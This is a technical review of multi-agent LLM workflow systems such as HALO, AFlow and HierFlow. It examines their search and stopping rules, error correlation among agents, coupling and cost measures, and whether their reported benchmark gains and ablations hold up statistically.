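| Worker | Score | Visits | UCT with the score undivided | UCT as printed in HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 0.75 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Rival | 0.40 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The search returns to the better worker if it uses the undivided score, but the printed rule sends it to the other worker, even if the better one has a perfect score. Under the printed rule, a worker's score counts for less with every visit, so the search spreads its visits almost evenly. The rule would be correct if v_i stood for a running total, so this may be a notation error that the released code doesn't share.

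The paper's pseudocode also differs from its text in having no selection step. It runs every worker that the role-design agents created, evaluates each output and passes the scores back. So it is hard to tell how selective the search was in the experiments.

Even the simpler version makes many calls. Suppose the example takes three subtasks: find the condition, count the integers, and check the count by another method. With two workers, each subtask needs one call to the planner, at least one to a role-design agent, two to the workers, and four to judge and score their outputs. The three subtasks therefore take at least 24 calls, and the rewriting adds four, for at least 28 in total.

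### Why agreement is a weak reason to stop

HALO stops when the planning agent declares the task complete, when the run reaches its maximum number of subtasks, or when an early-stopping rule is met. The rule ends the run once at least 66 percent of the completed subtasks give the same answer. In the example, the first subtask produces a condition and the second and third both produce 67, so two of the three agree, which is just enough to meet the rule.

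Hou and colleagues base this threshold on Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of computer systems that keep working when some components behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Such a system needs at least 3f + 1 components to tolerate f faulty ones. As Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a service with n copies must be able to continue after n − f replies, because f copies may never answer. But the copies that haven't answered may be correct and just slow, in which case up to f of the replies come from faulty copies. This can leave only n − 2f correct replies, which outnumber the f faulty ones only if n is greater than 3f.

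This argument depends on every copy doing the same job. In Castro and Liskov's system, all copies are deterministic, start in the same state, and execute the same requests in the same order, so any two working copies must agree. HALO's subtasks are supposed to be different jobs, so a good decomposition produces a condition, then a count, then perhaps a sum, results that need not match. The early-stopping rule can take effect only when the planner repeatedly asks for the complete answer, which is closer to self-consistency than to decomposition.

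DyLAN, an earlier system introduced in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used the idea in a more suitable place. Several agents answer the same question in parallel, and the run stops when more than two thirds of the agents in one round agree.

HALO's rule is also not justified numerically. Byzantine fault tolerance requires 3f + 1 components to tolerate f faults, so three components can't tolerate any, and agreement between two of three subtasks carries no Byzantine guarantee. If the first subtask produces a complete answer, 100 percent of the completed subtasks agree, and the rule as printed would end the run based on that one answer.

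The most serious weakness of the analogy is that it holds only if failures are independent. Castro and Liskov state this assumption and recommend that each copy run different code on a different operating system, with a different administrator and password. HALO's experiments use GPT-4o for every agent. If that model tends to overlook that 100 leaves remainder 1, the counter and the checker may both report 66, and the rule will accept that wrong answer.

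Models do repeat their own mistakes in this way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of the runs, and 48 percent of those confident answers were wrong. HALO's threshold is lower than 80 percent. The different instructions given to HALO's workers may not prevent shared errors. Ding's students also wrote their own prompts, and on 28 percent of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them.

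Much of this agreement arises because a model is more likely to give some wrong answers than others on each question, so even independent samples can repeat the same mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these tendencies and then simulated independent draws from them. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, and 59 to 78 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

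Better models don't remove the problem. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had copies of a model infer the hidden habits of teammates in cooperative tasks, and measured how often three copies were wrong about the same teammate:

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 3.4% | 16% |
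| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0.15% | 9% |

The stronger model makes about a third as many errors, but when one copy is wrong, the other two usually are too. The exact figures may not apply to HALO, because reading a teammate's habits is a different skill from mathematics.

Adding more agents of the same kind can't fix this. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that in a committee of similar agents, shared errors keep the error rate of majority voting above a minimum, however many members vote. Shared errors can also change which threshold works best, so two thirds isn't necessarily the right choice. Running the workers on different models would be closer to Castro and Liskov's advice, but would probably solve only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike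 among models that share a developer or base architecture, and also among models that are individually accurate.

Language-model agents may also fall short of the Byzantine guarantees in a setting that fits the theory better. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), 15 agents tried to agree on an integer while a growing number of hostile agents tried to prevent it. The group sometimes failed even when there were few enough hostile agents that theory guarantees agreement. The agents ran on a very small model (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters), and stronger models might do better.

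### One step at a time, or a whole plan first?

HALO's stepwise planning is useful when one result determines what to do next. In the counting problem, the second step should count remainders 0 and 1, but the first step has to find them. A planner that waits for that result can write a precise second subtask, or revise the plan if the first attempt fails.

Planning one subtask at a time is slower because the planner assigns each subtask only after the previous one finishes, so even independent subtasks run one after another. The planner also never produces a complete plan, so no one can check before the first subtask runs whether the subtasks cover the whole question.

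Planning everything at the start lets a system identify which subtasks can run in parallel and compare several plans before executing any. But the plan depends on predictions about the results of the early steps. HierFlow plans at the start and then has to repair the plan when those predictions are wrong.

### HierFlow: a graph above, code below

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HierFlow*, search on two levels. The upper level looks for a good task graph, in which each node is a subtask and each arrow means that one subtask needs another's result. The lower level looks for a good piece of executable code for each subtask. For the counting problem, the graph might be:

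```
                         +--> B: count remainder 0 --+
A: find the remainders --+                           +--> D: add the counts
                         +--> C: count remainder 1 --+
```

The system begins by asking a model for three different graphs. It scores each one with

J(G) = λ_0 J_dep + λ_1 J_cov + λ_2 J_snd + λ_3 J_sea,

and keeps the graph with the highest total. A model supplies the last three scores, each from 0 to 10. They measure whether the subtasks cover the question, whether the arrows make sense, and whether the graph is simple enough to execute and revise. The first score, J_dep, is a calculation with no model involved. It is the standard deviation of the number of arrows that touch each node, so it is high when a few subtasks have most of the connections.

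Li and colleagues describe J_dep as a measure of dependency complexity, but they add it, with uniform weights, to a total that the system maximises. As printed, the formula rewards lopsided graphs, which is odd, and the sign may well be a misprint. The effect is small beside the three scores that go up to 10 (a three-step chain would gain 0.47 before weighting), but J_dep is the only part of the total that doesn't depend on a model's rating.

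HierFlow then runs the graph in layers, starting with A, then B and C in parallel, then D. For each subtask, the model first tries to answer in one pass. If that answer looks doubtful, the system searches for a better one in a tree with a depth of at most three and at most three branches per node.

This lower search resembles AFlow and uses its selection formula with slightly different settings. Unlike AFlow, it can create several new candidates in one step, and it scores them differently because subtasks have no answer key. HierFlow runs each candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code. It uses the real output of earlier subtasks as input when available, and otherwise invents data in the right format. A candidate that crashes counts as a failure. A model scores the others out of 10 on each of four criteria: correctness, correct input and output format, reliability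 and usefulness. The system also runs each candidate three times and can lower the score if the results vary.

HierFlow has no counterpart to HALO's role-design agents. Its planner may attach an agent's name to each subtask, using placeholders such as "Agent_1" if it isn't given a list of agents. The specialization comes from the code that the lower search finds for each subtask.

### The gate

Searching for better code on every subtask would be expensive, so a gate decides where the search is worth running. For each subtask i, HierFlow calculates

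Z_i = S_i · U_i, with S_i ≈ log(b^d − M_i),

and runs the lower search if Z_i is above 4. S_i measures how much of the tree is still unexplored. With b = 3 branches and a depth of d = 3, b^d is 27, and M_i is the number of candidates that already exist. U_i measures uncertainty. It is high when the model that evaluated the current solution assigned low probabilities to the words of its own explanation.

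In practice, whether the gate opens depends almost entirely on U_i. At the first decision, every subtask has exactly one candidate, so S_i is log 26 for all of them. With natural logarithms that is 3.26, and the gate opens when U_i exceeds 1.23, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities the evaluator gave its words was below about 29 percent. After ten candidates, S_i is still 2.83, so the gate remains close to a simple threshold on U_i. If the evaluator gives high probability to the words of its explanation, the gate stays closed even when the solution is wrong.

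Li and colleagues tested the gate by running the lower search on every subtask in a set of MATH problems. The search improved 15 percent of subtasks with low Z values, 38 percent with medium values and 63 percent with high values. The rank correlation between Z and the size of the gain was 0.43. This is decent evidence that the gate selects subtasks where the search is more likely to help, although the gains were presumably measured with the same kind of model score that the search tries to raise.

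They also prove a bound for when every search uses about the same resources. If the gate picks k subtasks and m of them are not among the k that would gain most, the lost gain is at most m times the difference between the largest and smallest possible gains. The proof doesn't show that m will be small, which is why the measured correlation matters.

### Repairing the graph

A subtask signals that the graph needs repair if at least half of its candidate programs crashed, or if the scores of the working ones vary by more than a set amount. Widely varying scores suggest that the subtask may be badly defined.

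After such a signal, a model proposes three revised graphs. It may add, remove or rewrite unfinished subtasks, or change the arrows between them, but it is instructed to leave completed work alone. HierFlow picks the revision with the highest J. It stores subtask descriptions with the best code found for each, and reuses that code when a new description is similar enough (0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on shared characters and words). It can revise the graph up to 20 times.

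The system then recalculates the order of the subtasks, finds the first one that changed, and marks it and every later subtask as unfinished. This is safe but sometimes wasteful. If a repair changes B in the example and C comes after B in the order, HierFlow runs C again even though C doesn't use B's result.

HierFlow's repair mechanism responds to crashes and disagreement, so it can miss a mistake that every program shares. Suppose every program for subtask C counts with Python's range(1, 100), which leaves out 100. They all run without an error and return 33 instead of 34. If the evaluator also gives them similar scores, nothing triggers a repair, and D adds 33 and 33. HALO's early-stopping rule misses shared mistakes too.

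### Measuring coupling

Splitting a problem is easiest when the parts have little to do with one another. Li and colleagues try to put a number on this. For a graph G with N subtasks and |E| arrows, their coupling measure is

κ(G) = |E|/N + β · √( (1/N) Σ (d_i − d̄)² ) + η · (1/N) Σ o_i.

The first term is edge density, the number of arrows per subtask. In the second, d_i is the number of arrows that touch subtask i and d̄ is the average, so the term measures how unevenly the connections are spread. It is the same quantity as J_dep. In the third, o_i is 1 if subtask i needed a repair and 0 otherwise. This term is zero until the system has run something. The constants β and η are nonnegative weights.

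A three-step chain, A → B → C, has two arrows, so its edge density is 2/3, or 0.67. One arrow touches each end step and two touch the middle step, for an average of 4/3 arrows per step. The squared differences from that average are 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Their mean is 2/9, so the standard deviation is √(2/9), or 0.47.

Now connect all three, so that C needs the results of both A and B. There are three arrows and the density is 1. Two arrows touch every subtask, so the second term is zero. The table adds a few other graphs:

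| Graph | Edge density | Unevenness | N + \|E\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent subtasks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Three-step chain | 0.67 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Three fully connected subtasks | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The four-subtask counting graph | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Ten-step chain | 0.9 | 0.4 | 19 |
| Ten fully connected subtasks | 4.5 | 0 | 55 |

Before any repairs, the chain has κ = 0.67 + 0.47β, and the fully connected trio has κ = 1. If β is greater than about 0.71, the chain scores as more tightly coupled than the trio, although the trio contains every dependency in the chain and one more. The choice of β therefore matters for small graphs, but it makes little difference for ten subtasks because the densities are so far apart.

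κ also doesn't measure whether subtasks can run in parallel. The counting graph and the fully connected trio have the same κ, but B and C in the counting graph can run at the same time, while the trio's subtasks have to run in order. The dairy farmer's milk problem is also a chain, so its coupling looks moderate by this measure even though splitting it saves no time.

### What the cost theorem guarantees

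The cost theorem splits the cost of answering one question into three parts:

total cost = C_upper + Σ g_i c_i + C_repair.

C_upper is the computation used to propose, score and order the graphs and to make the first attempt at each subtask. In the middle term, g_i is 1 if the gate opens for subtask i and 0 otherwise, and c_i is the computation used by that search. C_repair covers revised graphs and repeated work. Li and colleagues show that C_upper grows at most in proportion to R · K · (N + |E|), where R is the maximum number of revisions and K is the number of graphs the model proposes each time. They used R = 20 and K = 3.

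By this bound, ten fully connected subtasks require nearly three times as much coordination as a ten-step chain, since N + |E| is 55 for the former and 19 for the latter. For three subtasks, the difference is only 6 against 5. Repairs add a term that grows at most in proportion to the number of subtasks that need repair, multiplied by R · K · (N + |E|). If a constant share of subtasks needs repair, this bound grows with the square of the number of subtasks, even in a simple chain. Splitting a problem into more pieces can therefore add substantial overhead even when the subtasks have few dependencies.

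The theorem adds up the computation used in a completed run and shows which parts grow with the number of arrows and repairs. It doesn't compare the total with the computation needed to search for one workflow without a graph, so it can't show that HierFlow uses less. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and present the theorem as a description of when the method should work well, not as a general guarantee of a speedup. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy or include the unevenness term of κ, so it gives no guidance on how to set β.

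Both the measure and the theorem use the planner's graph. If the planner omits an arrow showing that one subtask needs another's result, the problem looks less coupled and easier to coordinate than it is. The repair term can reveal the mistake later, but only if the missing information makes programs crash or their scores diverge.

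## What gains do the systems' authors report on coding and mathematics?

HALO, AFlow, MASS, MaAS and HierFlow all beat their competitors in the papers that introduced them. HALO's lead is the largest, at 14.6 percentage points over the next-best system. But in OpenAI's own tests, plain GPT-4o scores higher than HALO on two of HALO's three benchmarks. AFlow and HierFlow report smaller, more believable gains, at least over a single call to the same model.

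### HALO's scores

Hou and colleagues ran HALO and six competitors on GPT-4o. They used all 164 HumanEval problems, 13 percent of MMLU (about 2,070 questions) and 500 MATH problems, and averaged three runs. Scores are in percent:

| System | HumanEval | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (one agent) | 69.1 | 57.6 | 29.2 |
| CAMEL | 72.4 | 64.3 | 31.9 |
| Multi-agent debate | 73.7 | 66.3 | 32.6 |
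| AgentVerse | 75.2 | 67.5 | 34.4 |
| DyLAN | 81.7 | 70.1 | 35.2 |
| ADAS | 82.4 | 72.8 | 36.9 |
| HALO | 95.2 | 81.6 | 58.9 |

ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and actions such as tool calls. Hou and colleagues report that HALO beat it by 26.1 points on HumanEval, 24.0 on MMLU and 29.7 on MATH. They attribute the gains to HALO dividing planning, reasoning and checking among several agents, because one agent has too much to do when it handles all three.

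HALO's code interpreter, which the competitors apparently lacked, explains at least part of its gain on the coding test. A system that can run its draft code will catch many errors before it submits, however many agents it has. To test what the additional agents contributed, Hou and colleagues would have had to give the single agent an interpreter too.

### Is the single agent too weak?

A score of 29.2 percent on MATH is surprisingly low for GPT-4o. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 51.3 percent on MATH and 89.1 percent on HumanEval when given only the question.

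The MATH questions in that experiment were also harder. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* and HierFlow both use AFlow's selection, which has only level-5 problems, from four subjects. For HALO, Hou and colleagues sampled from all seven subjects and all five difficulty levels, in proportion to the full set. So HALO's 58.9 isn't comparable with the MATH scores of AFlow or HierFlow, and the ReAct agent's weakness is even more striking because its questions were easier.

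OpenAI publishes its own results in *simple-evals* (2025), which is a better check because it covers the same model. OpenAI gave the model simple instructions and no worked examples, and let it reason step by step. The GPT-4o row shows the range over three versions of the model:

| System | HumanEval | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct on GPT-4o, from the HALO paper | 69.1 | 57.6 | 29.2 |
| HALO on GPT-4o | 95.2 | 81.6 | 58.9 |
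| GPT-4o, from OpenAI | 90.2–91.0 | 85.7–88.7 | 68.5–76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 87.2 | 82.0 | 70.2 |

HALO scored at least 4.1 points below plain GPT-4o on MMLU and at least 9.6 points below it on MATH, where it also trailed plain GPT-4o mini by 11.3 points. Chance can't explain these gaps, since the statistical error of HALO's scores is about 0.9 points on MMLU and 2.2 on MATH.

Something in the experiment must have lowered GPT-4o's scores. Poor prompts or a grader that failed to recognize correct answers seem more likely causes than the 2,048-token limit Hou and colleagues set on each reply. That limit could cut off some long solutions in mathematics, but an MMLU answer needs only one letter, and the ReAct agent fell about 30 points short there too. ReAct's format may also be a handicap if the agent has no tools.

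Whatever the cause, it probably affected HALO too. HALO's gain of almost 30 points on MATH may then come largely from recovering accuracy lost because of the setup. The gain is not evidence that HALO can solve problems GPT-4o can't solve alone.

HumanEval is the only benchmark on which HALO beat OpenAI's figures, by 4 to 5 points, or about seven or eight problems. In Zhang and colleagues' AFlow experiments, GPT-4o with a direct prompt scored 93.9 percent, higher than OpenAI's figures, although on 131 of the 164 problems. HALO, which used a code interpreter, scored 1.3 points more than that.

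The ADAS baseline is also doubtful. The HALO paper reports a HumanEval score of 82.4 for ADAS, the same score as in the AFlow paper, where ADAS ran on GPT-4o mini. Three runs over 164 problems, with one attempt per problem, cannot produce 82.4, because 405 successes out of 492 round to 82.3 percent and 406 round to 82.5. However, 108 successes on AFlow's 131-problem test set do round to 82.4. Hou and colleagues may therefore have taken the number from the AFlow paper and compared HALO on GPT-4o with ADAS on a weaker model. This evidence is only suggestive, because HALO's own score of 95.2 is also impossible with one attempt per problem, and several attempts per problem would explain both scores.

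### Percentage points and relative gains

AFlow's main reported result is a 5.7 percent average improvement over hand-designed methods. HALO's is a 14.4 percent improvement over its best competitor, but the two figures are in different units.

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks and got an average of 80.3 percent. The best hand-designed method, self-consistency with five samples, averaged 76.0. The difference is 4.3 percentage points. Dividing it by 76.0 gives the relative gain of 5.7 percent. Hou and colleagues also write a percent sign, but they subtract one score from the other, so their gains are in points. (The average gain in their main results is 14.6. The 14.4 in the abstract matches the average for five difficult MMLU subjects.)

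| Comparison | Average scores | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow over self-consistency | 80.3 and 76.0 | 4.3 | 5.7% |
| AFlow over direct prompting | 80.3 and 72.8 | 7.5 | 10.3% |
| AFlow over ADAS | 80.3 and 67.2 | 13.1 | 19.5% |
| HALO over ADAS | 78.6 and 64.0 | 14.6 | 22.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report that AFlow achieved a 57 percent relative improvement over ADAS on MATH and MBPP. The gain looks larger because ADAS scored low, at 35.4 percent on MATH and 53.4 percent on MBPP. GPT-4o mini scored 48.6 and 71.8 percent with a direct prompt, so the ADAS workflows made the model much worse, and beating them by a wide margin is weak evidence that AFlow helps. Self-consistency and direct prompting are much more informative baselines.

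### Which differences are larger than chance?

A benchmark is a sample of possible problems, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of problems. With 164 problems, it is 1.7 points for a score of 95 percent and 3.0 points for a score of 82 percent. For the difference between two independent scores, the errors combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously if it is at least twice its standard error. On HumanEval, that gives:

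| Comparison | Scores | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO and ADAS | 95.2 and 82.4 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| HALO and GPT-4o, OpenAI's highest score | 95.2 and 91.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| AFlow and direct prompting | 94.7 and 87.0 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| AFlow and self-consistency | 94.7 and 91.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

HALO's lead over ADAS is well beyond chance, but the comparison could still mislead if the ADAS baseline was poor. HALO's lead over OpenAI's GPT-4o score is within the range of chance. AFlow clearly improved on a single call, but it solved only four more problems out of 131 than self-consistency did.

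This calculation treats the two scores as independent, which tends to overstate the error when both systems answer the same problems. A paired test, which uses only the problems where the two systems disagree, would be more sensitive, but a four-problem lead still wouldn't be statistically significant. Even if AFlow had solved four problems that self-consistency missed, and missed none that self-consistency solved, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. Repeating the runs doesn't help much either, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but still tests the same 131 problems.

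AFlow's results on larger test sets are more useful. On the 341 test problems of MBPP, it scored 83.4 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for the best hand-designed methods, a difference of about three standard errors. On MATH, it scored 56.2 percent against 50.8, a suggestive difference of 1.7 standard errors. On GSM8K, it led by only 0.7 points, less than one standard error. The convincing gain is on MBPP, where AFlow's workflow can run its programs against tests and repair them.

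The AFlow abstract also reports that smaller models with searched workflows outperform GPT-4o on specific tasks at 4.55 percent of the cost. On HumanEval, GPT-4o mini with its AFlow workflow scored 94.7 percent and GPT-4o with a direct prompt scored 93.9 percent, a difference of one problem, which is too small to justify "outperform." Matching the larger model at about a twentieth of the price would still be worthwhile if the cost of the search is spread over enough questions.

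### HierFlow's narrow lead

Li and colleagues ran every system on GPT-4o mini, and HierFlow scored highest on all five benchmarks, but its margins over the runner-up on coding and mathematics were tiny. DyFlow, the runner-up on two of these benchmarks, uses a trained designer and adjusts the workflow while it runs.

| Benchmark | Direct prompting | Best competitor | HierFlow | Lead over the competitor |
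|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.02 | 92.37 (DyFlow) | 93.13 | 1 problem of 131 |
| MBPP | 71.85 | 82.11 (MaAS) | 82.40 | 1 problem of 341 |
| GSM8K | 87.39 | 92.51 (MaAS) | 92.70 | 2 problems of 1,055 |
| MATH | 47.33 | 52.67 (DyFlow) | 53.70 | 5 problems of 486 |

These results don't establish that HierFlow is more accurate than MaAS or DyFlow. The stronger claim is that it gets similar accuracy without the training on labelled questions that MaAS needs for each new dataset. HierFlow's gains over direct prompting are much larger, at 5 to 11 points, and exceed three standard errors on MBPP and GSM8K. They take a lot of computation. On MATH, HierFlow used about 61,000 tokens and four minutes per question, at a cost of two cents.

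Li and colleagues describe their scores as averages of three runs, but they don't look like averages. All 48 coding and mathematics scores correspond to a whole number of solved problems. HierFlow's 93.13 on HumanEval, for example, is 122 out of 131. If the three runs differed, as the reported standard deviations imply, their average would be a whole number of problems only about a third of the time. The scores may be medians or results from single runs. This wouldn't affect the large gains over direct prompting, but a lead of one or two problems could easily reverse in another run.

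### The baseline can move more than the gain

Three papers tested GPT-4o mini with a direct prompt on the same benchmarks, with test sets of the same size:

| Source | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 |
| *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* | 89.1 | 72.6 | 87.0 | 51.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 87.0 | 71.9 | 87.4 | 47.3 |

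The MBPP scores agree closely, which is another reason to trust the gains there. The GSM8K scores differ by up to 5.7 points, far more than sampling error would explain with over a thousand questions. Differences in prompt wording and in how the grader extracts the final number probably caused this.

The reported gains on GSM8K are no larger than the difference between papers' scores for direct prompting. HierFlow scores 92.70, 5.3 points above the direct prompt in its own paper, but the direct prompt in the AFlow paper scored 92.7. Part of a workflow's gain may come from better formatting, since AFlow's designer can learn the accepted answer format from its error log. Better formatting is useful, but one well-written prompt could achieve the same improvement.

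A gain can also shrink when other researchers run the system. AFlow beat direct prompting on HumanEval by 7.7 points in its own paper, but by only 3.8 points when Li and colleagues re-ran it.

### MaAS and MASS

MaAS's strongest reported results are on cost. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* that it outperformed existing hand-built and automated systems by 0.54 to 11.82 percent, at 6 to 45 percent of their inference cost (the cost of answering questions after training). On MATH, its training cost was 15 percent of AFlow's and its inference cost was 25 percent of AFlow's. The wide range of gains is hard to interpret because it depends on the weakest systems in the comparison.

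Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that MaAS is about as accurate as AFlow. MaAS scored 0.8 points higher on HumanEval, 0.9 on MBPP, 1.3 on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH. Matching AFlow at a quarter of the inference cost would matter more than these small leads, and the saving is plausible because MaAS can give easy questions fewer steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested MASS on eight tasks, including MATH, MBPP and HumanEval, with models from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. They report that it beat ADAS, AFlow and the hand-designed methods by a substantial margin. They also compared MASS with a single agent whose prompt an automatic optimizer had improved. This baseline is more demanding than the single agents in the HALO, AFlow and HierFlow experiments because it separates the benefit of better instructions from that of more agents.

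Zhou and colleagues' tests of individual building blocks are less favourable to teams. They optimized the prompts in each block and compared it with a single agent. On HotpotQA, only debate helped, with a gain of 3 percent, and the other blocks made no difference or lowered the score. The pattern was similar on a coding task in which the model predicts the output of a test. A search over arrangements can therefore help simply by leaving out harmful ones.

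### What can a nearly solved benchmark still show?

These experiments mostly used models from 2024, which still made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. Newer models make very few on the same tests. OpenAI's results table lists o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting, run without tools or a team of agents. It scored 99.3 percent on HumanEval, missing about one problem, and 98.2 percent on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH. OpenAI stopped adding models to the table in July 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

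GSM8K is in a similar state. OpenAI doesn't list GSM8K, but describes MGSM, a multilingual set of similar grade-school problems, as saturated for its newer models. GSM8K also has flawed reference answers, so even a perfect system would score below 100 percent.

High scores on HumanEval no longer track ability well. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.4 percent, below all three versions of GPT-4o, although it scored 97.8 percent on MATH-500 and no version of GPT-4o scored above 77 percent on MATH. o3 is unlikely to be the worse programmer. When scores are this high, details such as code formatting may affect them as much as whether the model can solve the problem.

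Small gains are also very hard to detect when scores are close to 100 percent. Distinguishing 98 percent from 99 percent at two standard errors takes about 1,200 problems if the scores are independent. HumanEval has 164, so it is almost impossible to show an improvement there with a workflow built on a current model.

A nearly solved benchmark is still useful for measuring cost. If a workflow lets a cheap model match an expensive model's score, it saves money on that kind of task. The benchmark can also show that workflows do worse than a direct prompt, as ADAS's did. But it contains almost no problems that a strong model can't solve in a single attempt, so it can't show whether decomposition would let the model solve them.

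## Which components carry the gains?

The evidence is strongest for simple components: running code, writing detailed instructions and, on some tasks, sampling several answers. Planning appears to help in HALO and HierFlow, but it is hard to separate the benefit of a good plan from that of the extra model calls it requires. There is almost no evidence that specialist roles such as "physicist" or "code reviewer" add anything. Most of the evidence comes from ablations, which remove or replace one component and measure the change in score. The rest comes from researchers who examined the workflows that searches produced.

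### What an ablation can show

If removing a component lowers a system's score, the component was helping in some way, though not necessarily for the reason its designers give. A planning agent, for example, also makes the rest of the system run once per subtask, so removing it removes many other model calls too.

On the counting problem (how many integers n from 1 to 100 make n² − n divisible by 6?), removing HALO's planner cuts the number of calls from at least 28 to 11. With the planner, HALO works on three subtasks and produces six worker answers. Without it, HALO treats the question as a single task and produces two. The 11 calls consist of four for rewriting, one for role design, two for the workers, and four to judge and score their outputs. The smaller system might well score lower even if the planner's subtasks were useless, because it has fewer chances to find and correct an error.

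Components also depend on one another. HierFlow repairs its task graph when the candidate programs for a subtask crash or when their scores vary widely. Without the search that writes those programs, each subtask has only one candidate and therefore only one score, so only a crash can trigger a repair. Removing the program search therefore also disables part of the task-graph search. Because of this dependence, the performance drops from separate ablations need not add up to the system's total gain.

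A more informative test would replace the planner with a control that uses the same amount of compute. The system could give its workers the whole question several times, along with their earlier attempts, for as many rounds as the planner would have used. If the score stayed the same, the benefit would come from retrying rather than decomposition. Neither the HALO nor the HierFlow experiments include this control.

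### Planning and question rewriting in HALO

Hou and colleagues ran two ablations on HALO. In the first, they removed the planning agent and passed on the rewritten question as a single task. The average score fell by 11.3 points:

| System | HumanEval | MMLU | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 95.2 | 81.6 | 58.9 | 78.6 |
| HALO without the planner | 83.8 | about 73.3 | 44.7 | 67.3 |
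| ADAS | 82.4 | 72.8 | 36.9 | 64.0 |
| ReAct (one agent) | 69.1 | 57.6 | 29.2 | 52.0 |

(The MMLU score without the planner is calculated from the average drop and the other two scores.) All three drops are more than three standard errors, so chance can't explain them. The planner, or the calls that come with it, matters to HALO's performance.

Without its planner, HALO still beats the ADAS baseline, by 7.8 points on MATH and by a negligible 1.4 on HumanEval. This version also beats the single ReAct agent by 15.3 points on average, compared with 26.6 for the full system. So more than half of HALO's advantage over a single agent in these experiments doesn't depend on breaking the question into steps.

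In the second ablation, Hou and colleagues removed the four rewriting agents and sent the user's original question straight to the rest of the system, which lowered the average score by 5.3 points. If the two effects were additive, about 10 points of HALO's lead over ReAct would remain to be explained by role design, the tree search, the code interpreter and differences in prompting. Hou and colleagues credit the role-design agents and the tree search with HALO's lead over other multi-agent systems, but they ablated neither, so there is no direct evidence that either one helps.

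Comparing HALO with plain GPT-4o makes the planner's contribution harder to interpret. Without the planner, HALO scored at least 6.4 points below OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o on HumanEval, even though HALO had a code interpreter, and at least 23.8 points below them on MATH. If the experimental setup lowered every score, the planner may recover part of the loss by giving the workers another attempt, and a simple retry loop might recover just as much.

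Another odd result is that rewriting helped most on MMLU, where the score fell from 81.6 to 75.4 percent without it. MMLU questions are already clear and have four labelled options, so a rewriting agent should have little to clarify. Perhaps the rewritten prompt states the output format explicitly, which would make answers easier to grade. If so, a single line in the original prompt could replace four model calls.

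Rewriting the question can also lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe an edit from an AFlow search on GSM8K that added a step to rephrase the problem. The rephrased version overemphasized discounts, and accuracy fell. AFlow could discard the edit because it had tested it on questions with known answers, whereas HALO rewrites every question without such a check.

### Code search contributes more than the graph in HierFlow

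HierFlow's ablations are more useful because Li and colleagues report the tokens and cost of each version. They used GPT-4o mini on the 486 MATH test problems:

| Version | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HierFlow | 61,049 | $0.020 | 53.70% | 261 |
| No task graph | 101,785 | $0.036 | 51.23% | 249 |
| Graph fixed at the start | 42,628 | $0.013 | 50.62% | 246 |
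| No code search for subtasks | 20,642 | $0.006 | 48.77% | 237 |
| No gate (search every subtask) | 83,313 | $0.027 | 55.14% | 268 |

The version without a task graph searches for code that solves the whole question at once. It used 67 percent more tokens than the full system but solved 12 fewer problems. A shortage of model calls can't explain that loss, so this is the best evidence in either system that decomposition itself helps. The benefit seems to be mostly lower token use, since smaller subtasks give the code search less to explore.

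Removing the code search caused the largest drop, but it also cut token use by two thirds. The remaining system is a planner that draws a graph, revises it after crashes and answers each subtask in one pass. It solved only seven more problems than a direct prompt, and two fewer than self-consistency with five samples. Planning alone therefore did very little here, in contrast to its large effect in HALO.

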